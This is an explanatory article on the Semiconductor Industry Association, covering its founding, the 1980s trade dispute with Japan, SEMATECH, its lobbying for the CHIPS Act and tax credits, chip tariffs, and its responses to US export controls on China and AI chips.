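# The Semiconductor Industry Association: chip subsidies, export controls and the governance of AI computing power

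## What the association is and how it began, 1977–2017

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the trade group and Washington lobby of the US chip industry. Five chip executives founded it in 1977, and it has since pressed the federal government to open foreign markets, pay for research and, more recently, subsidize factories.

In its 2025 release *Dr. Lisa Su, AMD Chair and CEO, Elected Chair*, SIA claims to represent 99% of the US industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. The first figure gives little information about small firms, because a few large companies earn most of the revenue. The second is presumably also a share of revenue. The directory Association Insight, in *Semiconductor Industry Association*, counts only 86 member companies, which can hardly include two-thirds of the chip firms outside the US.

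Most of the board's members run chip companies. SIA's 2024 board list includes the heads of Micron, Qualcomm, Microchip and others, while Nvidia's representative was its general counsel. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, chaired the board in 2026 after being elected in November 2025. SIA announced Forsyth's election as the new chair on 19 November 2026 in *John Forsyth, Cirrus Logic President and CEO, Elected Chair*. His term presumably likewise covers the following year, 2027.

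A hired president runs the organization day to day. George Scalise did so from 1997 to 2010, followed by Brian Toohey, and John Neuffer held the job from January 2015 to September 2026. Neuffer had lived in Japan for 11 years and then worked on Japan at the Office of the US Trade Representative, according to SIA's *John Neuffer Named President & CEO of SIA* (2014). The experience suited SIA, which had made its name in a trade fight with Japan. Michael Robbins, president since 1 October 2026, came from the trade association for drones and robotics. He had earlier been chief of staff to the late Representative John Dingell of Michigan, according to CEO Update's *Michael Robbins to lead chip group*.

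SIA is small for the industry it represents. It took in $16 million in 2024 and spent $14.7 million, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica. Its political action committee, which gives to candidates, took in only $33,416 for the 2026 election cycle through the end of June, according to ProPublica's page on the committee.

SIA reported spending $450,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $500,000 in the same quarter of 2025 and $370,000 in the same quarter of 2023. At the recent rate, it would spend a little under $2 million in a full year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times its 2024 budget. That implies Nvidia spent about $700,000 in all of 2024, when SIA spent $400,000 in the third quarter alone. In a single year, Nvidia went from spending much less than its trade association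 to spending more than twice as much.

The subjects of SIA's lobbying also changed. In early 2023 it listed export controls only in general terms and named no pending bill about them. In early 2025 it listed the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. A year later it named eight bills on chip controls and smuggling. Each filing listed three in-house lobbyists.

Readers often confuse SIA with SEMI, an older and richer association. SEMI began in 1970 as a group of companies that sell chipmaking equipment, and it now represents suppliers of equipment and materials around the world. SEMI (2026), for example, announced new advisory board members from two materials companies, Chemours and Qnity. It also runs trade shows and sets technical standards, and it took in $108.9 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data. The two groups often want the same policies from Washington,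 but their interests can conflict. A rule that stops a US toolmaker from selling to a Chinese factory reduces sales for SEMI's members but may protect SIA's members from a competitor.

### Chips, export controls and compute governance

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design and sell chips, but they pay others to make them in fabs, factories that build circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs the most important fabs for advanced designs, while Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments design chips and also make their own. Every fab depends on equipment from a few suppliers. One of them, ASML of the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest patterns.

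An AI chip is a processor built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which takes many small calculations that a chip can do at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of work. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, uses an image recognition contest to show the combined effect of more computing power and more data. No team got its error rate below 25% in 2010 or 2011. The neural network AlexNet broke that threshold in 2012, and investment in the field grew rapidly.

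Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US controls on commercial chips. BIS can restrict exports by product, destination or named customer, and it can also control some goods made abroad with US technology.

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing power needed to build and run it. Hwang was early in proposing hardware as a tool of AI policy. Chips are made by known companies, have to be shipped, and sit in buildings drawing power, so they are easier to track than trained models, which anyone can copy in minutes. Several stages of the supply chain also depend on only a few firms, so a government has few companies to watch. Many of those firms belong to SIA. The association would have a say in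 any scheme to count, locate or ration AI chips, because the scheme would need either its members' help or a law that compels them.

### The founders and their first law

The five founders were Robert Noyce of Intel, Jerry Sanders of AMD, Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor, Wilfred Corrigan of Fairchild and John Welty of Motorola. They were competitors, though all but Welty had worked at Fairchild, the company from which much of Silicon Valley descends. They came together mainly because of Japan, where the government and large electronics companies had begun a joint research programme on advanced chips in 1976. The Americans had no common voice to respond to it. The World Economic Forum's profile of SIA similarly describes the association as a platform for the US industry's position on trade and technology.

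One of SIA's early successes was a law against copying chip layouts. A competitor could buy a chip, photograph its layers under a microscope and reproduce the layout for a fraction of what the original had cost to develop. Patents rarely covered a layout, and copyright law did not extend to useful objects. SIA's members asked Congress for something in between, and the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protected the pattern of a chip's layers for ten years. The Act still let engineers take a chip apart to study it and design their own. It offered full protection to foreign companies only if their governments gave Americans similar rights, and Japan passed a matching law the next year. SIA learned from this that access to the US market could be used as leverage, and it soon applied the lesson on a larger scale.

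### The trade fight with Japan

By the early 1980s Japanese companies led the world in DRAMs, the high-volume memory chips that hold a computer's working data. Prices collapsed in the slump of 1985, and Intel, which had started as a memory company, stopped making DRAMs.

In June 1985 SIA petitioned the government under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. SIA asked mainly for help in selling to Japan, because its members' customers included US computer makers, who liked cheap memory and would have fought a tariff on it. Its main evidence was that US companies had more than half of chip sales in Europe but only about a tenth in Japan, where their share had barely grown as the country removed its formal barriers. Individual companies handled the more divisive complaint that Japanese firms were dumping chips, meaning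 selling them abroad below cost or below the price at home. Micron brought a case on DRAMs, and Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought one on another type of memory chip.

The United States and Japan signed an agreement in September 1986. The US government suspended the dumping cases, and in return Japanese producers accepted minimum prices, which the US Commerce Department calculated from each company's costs. The Japanese government also agreed to monitor export prices to other countries and to encourage purchases of foreign chips. In a confidential side letter, it recognized the US industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of Japan's market within five years.

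Six months later the US government saw little change. In April 1987 President Reagan put tariffs of 100% on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, television sets and power tools. He left out chips, again so that US chip buyers would not bear the cost. Reagan lifted some of the tariffs within the year, once dumping in other countries had eased, but those tied to market access remained in place until the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991.

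The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from around a tenth in 1986 and passed 20% at the end of 1992. Almost everything else about the effects of the US–Japan semiconductor agreement is disputed.

Participants argued for years about what the letter committed Japan to. American negotiators and SIA treated the 20% as a promise. Japanese officials said they had only taken note of a hope, which is closer to the letter's wording. The 1991 renewal made the figure public, with a statement that it was not a guarantee.

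Economists have criticized the minimum prices most harshly. DRAMs became scarce and expensive in 1987 and 1988, and US computer makers had to pay more for them. Most US chip companies had already stopped making them, so most of the gain went to the Japanese producers the agreement was supposed to discipline. Kenneth Flamm argued in *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996) that the agreement had helped those producers restrict output together. The European Community also objected, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan's policing of export prices to third countries broke world trade rules.

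The market-share target divides opinion more evenly. Laura Tyson, in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992), defended it as a second-best answer to a market that ordinary trade rules had failed to open. Douglas Irwin, in *Managed Trade* (1994), objected to import targets on principle, arguing that they push governments to organize the cartels that trade policy should break up. The timing of the rise in sales gives Tyson's view some support. But buyers in those years were also turning to microprocessors and other chips in which US companies led anyway, and no one can cleanly separate the effect of that shift from the effect of the target. It is similarly hard to tell whether the agreement saved the US industry. US companies retook first place in world sales in the early 1990s, but they were helped by Intel's processors and by South Korean competitors who undercut Japan in memory.

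The angry computer makers formed their own lobby in 1989. SIA reached a compromise with it, and the two groups jointly proposed keeping the 20% target and dropping the minimum prices. The 1991 agreement followed that outline.

### Shared research, with and without federal money

SIA also responded to Japanese competition by organizing joint research. In 1982 it set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a modest scheme that still exists. Through it, companies pool money for university projects too far from any product to give one of them an edge. The projects also train graduate students, whom the same companies then hire.

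SEMATECH was a far larger project. SIA's leaders wanted a consortium to improve how US companies manufactured chips, with the government paying half the cost. They argued that the armed forces could not depend on foreign chips. The government provided $500 million over five years through the Defense Department, or about $1 billion in 2022 dollars. Fourteen companies formed the consortium in 1987. It opened in Austin, Texas, in 1988, with Noyce as its first chief executive.

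SEMATECH's members soon found that they were reluctant to share manufacturing secrets with one another. The consortium turned instead to helping the US companies that supplied their equipment, where members' interests were more closely aligned. This did not always work. SEMATECH invested heavily in GCA, a Massachusetts maker of the machines that print circuits on wafers. GCA's technology improved, but customers had already switched to Japanese suppliers, and the factory closed in 1993. Smaller chipmakers also complained. T.J. Rodgers, head of Cypress Semiconductor, called the consortium a subsidy for large companies. Three of the fourteen founding members had left by 1993.

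The best-known attempt to measure SEMATECH's effect is a 1996 study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who compared member companies with other US chipmakers. They estimated that membership had reduced the companies' combined research spending by roughly $300 million a year. If the companies had stopped duplicating each other's work, they were getting the same knowledge for less money, which is a real gain. But they then had good reason to pay for the consortium themselves, which weakens the argument for public money. SEMATECH's board seems to have reached a similar view, since it gave up federal matching funds after 1996 and opened the consortium to foreign companies. SEMATECH moved to Albany, New York, in 2007 and had wound down by 2015.

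SIA also began working with foreign chip industries on trade. When the agreement with Japan ran out in 1996, the US and Japanese industries founded the World Semiconductor Council, in which chip associations from the main producing countries agree on joint requests to their governments. SIA backed the 1996 Information Technology Agreement, under which dozens of countries abolished tariffs on chips and computers. Its smaller activities have included work on chemical rules and counterfeit chips, and the annual Robert N. Noyce Award.

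The technology roadmaps may have been SIA's most useful work in this period, and they needed hardly any public money. From 1992 its engineers published a forecast, looking about fifteen years ahead, of how small and fast chips would have to become and which problems had to be solved first. The tables marked problems with no known solution in red. A company that made lenses or chemicals could see what its customers would need and when, and start work years before the first order. European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese associations joined at the end of the 1990s. The last edition came out in 2016. By then only a handful of companies could still afford to build the most advanced fabs, and they had less use for a public plan.

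## The campaign for chip subsidies, 2020–2026

By 2020 the few companies that could still afford the most advanced fabs were building most of them in Asia, and SIA wanted federal money to bring some to the United States. SIA's *Strengthening the US Semiconductor Industrial Base* (2020) based the case for funding on the pandemic, American designers' dependence on Asian factories, and $100 billion in Chinese subsidies. SIA published supporting figures in September.

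### The 2020 incentives report

*Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020) estimated the cost of building a fab in different countries and running it for ten years. Two of its four authors worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and two for SIA. They considered three typical new fabs, one making advanced processors, one making flash memory, and one making the analog chips that manage power in cars and aircraft. For each, they added up land, buildings, equipment and ten years of running costs, then subtracted the government's contribution. The processor and memory fabs each needed about $20 billion up front, and the analog fab about $5 billion.

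On this measure, a US fab cost roughly 30% more than the same fab in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37% to 50% more than one in China. Varas and colleagues attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives and the rest to wages, utilities and construction. American incentives, mostly from states and cities, covered 10% to 15% of a fab's ten-year cost, compared with 25% to 30% in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore.

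Lobbyists most often used another number, the fall in the US share of world chipmaking capacity from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. Rittener, Intel's head of government affairs, was among those who repeated it. The share fell because world capacity grew by 11% a year, while American capacity grew by about 7%. Varas and colleagues called Asian government support a major factor, but they also noted that many US companies had chosen to design chips and pay foreign factories to make them. SIA left out that qualification when it lobbied. In a sheet that cited the relevant sections of the defense bill, SIA (2020) attributed the decline to "lack of govt. incentives". A 2020 cost comparison cannot establish that, because it contains no evidence about why companies built where they did in 1995 or 2005.

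SIA also overstated the gains from subsidies. Varas and colleagues expected the US to gain nine large fabs by 2030 with no new federal programme, 14 with a $20 billion programme and 19 with $50 billion. The 19 fabs would employ about 70,000 people. SIA's summary (2020) credited federal incentives with as many as 19 fabs and up to 70,000 jobs, although nine of those fabs were expected without them. If the jobs are spread evenly across the fabs, $50 billion buys ten fabs and about 37,000 jobs, roughly half what SIA claimed, at some $1.35 million a job. The US share of world capacity in 2030 would be 13% to 14% instead of 10%. That might still be worth the money as insurance against a war over Taiwan.

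Outsiders cannot check much of the model, because its inputs included BCG's experience on client projects and information from SIA members. Only six companies rated the competing countries as places to build. The authors assumed that companies would choose the United States once its extra cost fell to between 5% and 10%. They also assumed that the government would pay only for fabs that companies would not otherwise have built, but officials have no reliable way of knowing which fabs those are, and a tax credit goes to every builder that qualifies. The report makes a good case that US fabs cost more and that foreign subsidies explained much of the difference, but its estimates of how many fabs a given sum would buy are much less reliable.

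### From the report to the CHIPS Act

Congress created a grant programme for fabs in the annual defense bill, the NDAA, which became law on 1 January 2021. Congress did not fund the programme, and SIA spent the next year and a half lobbying for funding.

In February 2021 the heads of Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Micron and other chip companies wrote to President Biden asking for manufacturing grants or tax credits. In May SIA helped launch the Semiconductors in America Coalition, which brought in large customers such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The coalition asked for $50 billion, the larger of the two sums in the 2020 report. Carmakers, who were closing assembly lines for lack of chips, wanted the government to reserve some of the money for the kinds of chips they used, but the coalition told Congress to leave the immediate shortage to the industry. By December many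 carmakers had joined the campaign, and the heads of General Motors and Ford signed a letter to Congress alongside those of Apple and Alphabet. Companies also applied pressure individually, as when Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its Ohio fabs in June 2022 while the bill was stalled.

The last stage of the campaign split SIA's members. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments stood to receive both grants and tax credits for their fabs. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which had no fabs, could expect only indirect benefits while competitors such as Intel received billions. A House version of the tax credit had included chip design, but the Senate version covered only factories and equipment. In July 2022 Reuters reported that some designers were considering whether to oppose the package. SIA had asked for a credit that covered both design and manufacturing, but it backed the narrower bill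 and kept asking for a design credit.

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for Commerce Department research programmes. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost about $24 billion, but the credit had no ceiling, so its cost would depend on how much companies built.

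For ten years, companies that took grants could not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China, and they could expand production of older chips there only within narrow bounds. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules set the thresholds at 5% capacity growth for advanced fabs and 10% for older ones. The limits mattered most to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which already ran large fabs in China. SIA supported the bill with the limits in it. It later said that Washington should agree on investment restrictions with allied governments, presumably so that foreign competitors would face them too.

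### Workers, permits and the forecast for 2032

SIA then turned to obstacles that grants would not remove. In 2023 it published a study with the consultancy Oxford Economics that projected the industry's jobs to 2030 and compared them with the supply of new graduates at current rates of degree completion. David Isaacs, SIA's vice president of government affairs, summarized the results for the Senate Finance Committee on 14 May 2025 in *Testimony of David Isaacs* (Isaacs, 2025). The study estimated that about 67,000 of the new jobs it expected, or 58%, risked going unfilled.

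That projection assumes nothing changes, and employers can change a good deal by raising pay or training people themselves. Isaacs acknowledged in a footnote that competition over pay was one cause of high turnover. The study's argument is strongest for engineers with advanced degrees, who take years to train. More than half the students in the relevant US graduate programmes are foreign nationals. SIA therefore wanted the government to make it easier for companies to recruit and keep foreign graduates, and to steer more Americans into those programmes. A House bill in 2022 would have exempted many foreign graduates with science doctorates from the annual caps on green cards, but the final CHIPS Act left this out.

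Permits were easier to fix. Isaacs cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that some US fabs take more than 50 months to build, while fabs in East Asia take 28 to 32 months from the start of construction to volume production. SIA supported a law, signed in October 2024, that exempted many subsidized fabs from federal environmental review. The law came too late to help the first projects much, and it did not cover state or local permits.

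In 2024, BCG and SIA forecast that US capacity would grow by 203% between 2022 and 2032, after growing by 11% in the previous decade. They expected the US share of world capacity to rise only from 10% to 14%, because world capacity would also more than double. The expected change was larger for advanced processors. According to *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, analysts expected the US share of capacity below 10 nanometers to rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28% in 2032. Varas and colleagues had already given the US 28% in 2020, but they also counted 10-nanometer chips, which Intel was then making.

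The forecast depends on companies building what they have announced, and the early results are mixed. TSMC's first Arizona fab started volume production in late 2024, and Intel opened a new one nearby in 2025. However, Intel has moved the opening of its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, and Samsung postponed its fab in Taylor, Texas, by about two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists uncertainty about federal money and a lack of skilled workers among the reasons companies gave for delays. Weak customer demand and environmental planning also seem to have contributed. SIA was right that workers and permits would be a problem, but solving that problem would not have helped a company that had no customers for its chips.

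President Trump broke ground on a large expansion of TSMC's Arizona site in early December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). By the end of November, companies had announced more than 160 projects worth over $825 billion since the CHIPS Act, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Announcements on that scale make 14% look attainable, but they are a poor measure of capacity because a company can cancel a fab or leave the building empty until orders arrive.

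### Grants, shares and research money under Trump

Ten days before the 2024 election, Trump said, "that chip deal is so bad". The Belfer Center quotes the remark as a surprise turn against a law with support in both parties. Trump argued that tariffs would have brought the factories without any public money. The Trump administration later kept most of the subsidies but changed their terms.

In August 2025 Intel gave the US government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government now owns part of an SIA member that competes with several others, although the 2020 report had said that incentives of the kind it described would not involve government ownership of chip companies. No other recipient had announced a change to its award by July 2026, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

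The research money fared worse. The CHIPS Act had funded a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research body in the tradition of SEMATECH. In May 2025 Isaacs praised it for helping move inventions "from lab to fab", and cited SIA's estimate that each federal dollar spent on chip research had added $16.50 to national output. Three months later the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion that the previous administration had promised to Natcast, the nonprofit set up to run the center. Commerce called the arrangement unlawful.

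SIA did better on taxes. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35%, the rate proposed in one of two House bills that Isaacs had called promising. At 35%, every $100 billion of qualifying investment costs the Treasury $35 billion, almost as much as the whole grant programme. But Congress did not extend the credit or open it to chip design, which the other bill would have done, so the benefit again went to manufacturers rather than designers.

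### Tariffs and the memory shortage

In April 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation of chip imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. In its comments, SIA (2025) asked for domestic tax incentives and an agreement under which the United States and its allies would give one another's chips preferential treatment, but it did not oppose tariffs outright.

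Isaacs told the senators that if tariffs came anyway, they should target particular countries and products, exempt American content, and phase in while companies finished their US fabs. SIA worried most about equipment, which accounts for much of the cost of a fab and often has no American substitute. It calculated that each 1% increase in duties on a fab's inputs would raise construction costs by 0.64%. At that rate, a 25% tariff on all inputs would make a fab 16% more expensive and cancel about half the benefit of the 25% tax credit then in force. SIA has an interest in a high estimate, but tariffs on chipmaking tools do work against subsidies for chip factories.

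Trump announced a 100% chip tariff in August 2025, with exemptions for companies building in the United States. SIA (2025) responded cautiously, saying it was eager to learn about the tariff's scope and exemptions. The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was far narrower. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the rate is 25% and applies only to certain advanced processors. Most of those are excluded by exceptions for data centers, research, startups and other uses. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer imports largely escaped the tariff in the first half of 2026.

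This is close to the narrow tariff that SIA and others had asked for. The companies building data centers had even more at stake. One of their trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, estimated that ending the data-center exception would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. ITIF (2026) accepted the goal of more US production but argued that tariffs were the wrong way to reach it.

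The exception may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of it by 1 July 2026 and had not published one by late August. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the US, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In late November the administration was still using chip tariffs to press foreign companies to build in the US, according to 박.

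SIA was much quieter about memory chips, which AI data centers had made scarce and expensive. In June 2026 carmakers, retailers and other buyers appealed to the government over rising prices. SIA did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). In July SEMI, the equipment and materials association, sent the administration a letter opposing "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026). SIA had taken much the same position during the 2021 shortage. In 2026 it may have found taking a position awkward because its members include Micron, which sells memory, and Nvidia and AMD, which need large amounts of it for their AI chips.

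### The fight to extend the tax credit

The 35% credit applies only to factories whose construction begins by 31 December 2026. In May, SIA and other business groups asked Congress to extend it and to include chip design, according to I-Connect007's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*. Senate Finance Committee leaders called for an extension in August, according to Leddy of the tax news service Checkpoint. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the credit for five years. Samsung has its main US fabs in Texas, and TSMC is building in Arizona. Two days later, on 21 November, SIA urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

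Michel (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute, argues in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* that the credit has become a subsidy for data centers and the AI buildout, and that Congress should let it expire. The argument has grown stronger since 2022, because chipmakers with more orders than they can fill need less help to justify a new fab. SIA answers that companies would still build, but in countries that pay them to. John Neuffer, then SIA's president, called the credit "a major driver of America's recent semiconductor resurgence". Announced investment has risen greatly since the credit began, but nobody has convincingly separated the credit's effect from that of AI demand, which rose over the same years, or of Trump's tariff threats, which gave foreign companies another reason to announce American factories.

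York, an economist at the Tax Foundation, objects to favoring one industry. York would let every business deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, which removes a tax penalty on building without asking Congress to choose who deserves help. Isaacs argued that other governments already give chips special treatment, so equal treatment at home would leave US fabs at a disadvantage abroad. Congress in effect accepted both arguments in a July 2025 tax law that raised the chip credit, restored immediate deductions for equipment and temporarily extended them to many new factories. Chip companies can now use both the general tax break and their own, so the 2020 estimate of the cost gap is a poor guide to how much more help they need.

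Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, wants the credit to run until 2032, a year longer than the Senate bill would allow. He argues that a fab takes years to plan and build, so a long commitment is worth more to a company than a high rate for a short time. In his view, tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States, but the credit makes the investment affordable.

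## Export controls on China and the AI Diffusion rule, 2018–2025

While SIA was asking Washington for money to build fabs at home, it was also trying to keep its members' customers in China. SIA argues that chip companies need large sales to fund research. Designing a new chip costs about the same whether a company sells a million or ten million of them, so the companies with the most sales can spend the most on the next design, and better designs bring in more sales. The United States accounts for less than a quarter of world demand, so US companies need foreign customers to sustain this cycle. If Washington alone bans a sale and a South Korean or Chinese company makes a similar chip, the buyer still gets its chips, a foreign competitor gets the money, and US companies have less to spend on research. SIA concludes that such controls weaken the technological lead they are meant to protect.

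This works only if substitutes exist and other governments let their companies sell them. Both conditions usually hold for ordinary memory and analog chips but have been much more doubtful for the best AI chips.

### The March 2020 forecast

SIA commissioned Boston Consulting Group to estimate the damage from restricting trade with China. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020) models two scenarios, starting from 2018, when US companies had 48% of world chip sales and earned $49 billion, or 22% of their revenue, from Chinese device makers.

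In the milder scenario, the government keeps its existing restrictions on Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese companies. US companies lose 8 percentage points of market share and 16% of their revenue, or $36 billion a year. The banned sales account for only about $8 billion of this. Another $19 billion is lost because Chinese companies that can still buy American chips switch suppliers in case they are blacklisted next. Most of the rest comes from research cuts that make later products less competitive.

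The second scenario was a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers. In that case, US companies would lose 18 percentage points of market share and 37% of their revenue, or $83 billion, and South Korea would become the world leader.

The model relied heavily on assumptions about substitution. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that Chinese buyers had established non-US suppliers for 73% of their demand, and assumed that buyers would replace at least half of their American chips wherever such a supplier existed. They also assumed that companies would cut research spending in proportion to revenue or, at the high end of their ranges, cut it further to protect shareholders' returns. For the full ban, they assumed that foreign chipmakers could keep using American software and equipment to serve China, which the US government began to prevent within months.

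### SIA's response to each new restriction

SIA's first dispute with the Trump administration over China concerned imports. In 2018 the administration put a 25% tariff on Chinese chips, among many other goods. SIA agreed with the administration's complaints about stolen technology but opposed the chip tariff, because US companies made many of these chips at home and sent them to China only for assembly and testing. China retaliated with tariffs on a wide range of American goods, but according to Varas and Varadarajan, these tariffs covered only about 5% of its chip imports from the United States.

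In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, so US suppliers needed a licence to sell to it and would usually be refused. SIA pointed out a month later that companies could still lawfully supply some items. In May 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to some chips made abroad with American tools. SIA called this less damaging than other versions the government had considered, then protested in August when BIS adopted a much broader rule.

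The October 2022 rules shifted export controls from individual companies to China as a whole, requiring licences for advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The aims included holding back Chinese AI and supercomputing, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SIA (2022) said it understood the national security goal and asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and with international partners. This request was easy to agree with because SIA did not name a chip or customer that the rules should have excluded.

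The SIA's complaint about partner countries was more specific. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, announced their own controls in 2023. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes these as narrower than the American controls, and neither country named China as a target. An American toolmaker could therefore lose an order that a Japanese competitor was free to accept.

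In July 2023, as BIS prepared to tighten the rules, SIA (2023) argued that continued access to China was necessary to avoid undermining the CHIPS Act. The state-run newspaper China Daily (2023) quoted SIA's warning against "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions". Nellis and Freifeld (2023) reported for Reuters that SIA wanted no further restrictions until the government had consulted industry more extensively and assessed the existing ones.

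BIS went ahead with new rules in October 2023. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rules by slowing the connections between its chips to get below one of the legal thresholds, then selling the modified chips in China. The new rules removed that threshold and restricted chips based on their computing power instead. SIA (2023) again accepted the need to protect national security but objected to "overly broad, unilateral controls".

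In December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, along with more equipment and about 140 more companies. Chinese industry associations then warned their members that American chips were no longer safe to rely on. SIA rejected the warning, repeated that controls should be narrow, and asked both governments not to escalate. The warning fits the 2020 forecast, in which most of the direct loss came from customers that no rule yet restricted.

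SIA took a similar position on outbound investment, asking in August 2023 for rules that would let US chip companies compete on equal terms and keep access to China. It has also complained about Chinese support for older-generation chips. China now has about half of the world's capacity to make these chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

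### Sales and research since 2022

The 2020 forecast appears to have been wrong. The restrictions since 2022 go well beyond those in its milder scenario, yet US companies had 50.4% of world sales in 2024, according to SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025). In *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, SIA's research director, LaRocca (2026), put the 2025 share at 53.4%, the highest since 1984.

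| | 2018 | Forecast: existing limits stay | Forecast: full ban | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% |
| US companies' sales | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $425 billion |
| US companies' research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $76.8 billion |

The market shares are the fairest comparison because the dollar forecasts are based on the size of the market in 2018. The sources also count sales and research somewhat differently, but these differences are too small to explain the 13-point gap.

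Research spending rose too, from about $59 billion in 2022 to $70 billion in 2024 and $76.8 billion in 2025, but it does not follow sales very closely. In 2025 sales grew by a third and research spending by about a tenth. According to SIA's factbook, companies did not cut research at the same rate when sales fell steeply in 2001 and 2002. A company that loses Chinese customers may likewise protect its research budget for some years, which would make the link between sales and research looser than SIA's argument requires, at least in the short run.

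The AI boom makes it hard to tell how the controls affected US chip sales. World sales of memory chips rose by 79.3% in 2024, and sales of logic chips, which include AI processors, rose by 20.8%, while sales of analog chips and microcontrollers fell. Demand for AI chips could easily have hidden a large loss in China, and nobody can observe what US companies would have sold without the controls. SIA attributes the decline in shipments to China since 2022 partly to the controls. But Nvidia has often been unable to meet demand for its AI chips, so it presumably sold many of the chips it could not sell to China to other customers. The loss would be greater in a slump, or for a product with only one market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the government restricted the H20, a chip the company had designed for China.

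ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete break with China and estimates that it would cost US chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year, or about a quarter of their 2024 sales. The 2020 forecast of a full ban gives a similar proportion if one leaves out the later losses from reduced research. No government has adopted such a policy, and ITIF acknowledges that the actual controls are far more limited.

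*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best independent evidence for SIA's position. It compares American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies and institutions on US control lists with similar companies in the same industry. The suppliers' share prices showed an abnormal decline of 2.5% after a customer was listed, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined. The suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and did not find replacements at home or in friendly countries in the following three years. The listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing non-US suppliers earned more.

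This supports much of what SIA says about substitution. However, the suppliers came from many industries, and the study measures the effect of listing individual companies, not the countrywide rules of 2022. A fall in market value is also investors' one-time estimate, not a yearly loss of sales. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests most of the companies did not expect a lasting decline in their opportunities.

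There is less evidence that lost sales weaken innovation. Compton (2026), in *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls*, found no significant effect of the October 2022 rules on US companies' research spending or on their holdings of patents and similar assets. The paper is an undergraduate thesis, and its few years of data from a small number of companies could easily miss a moderate effect.

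SIA's critics also dispute how much the controls have encouraged China to make its own chips. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China was subsidizing its toolmakers long before 2022. One of them, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. China would have tried to replace American suppliers anyway, though the controls gave its chip buyers a stronger reason to cooperate.

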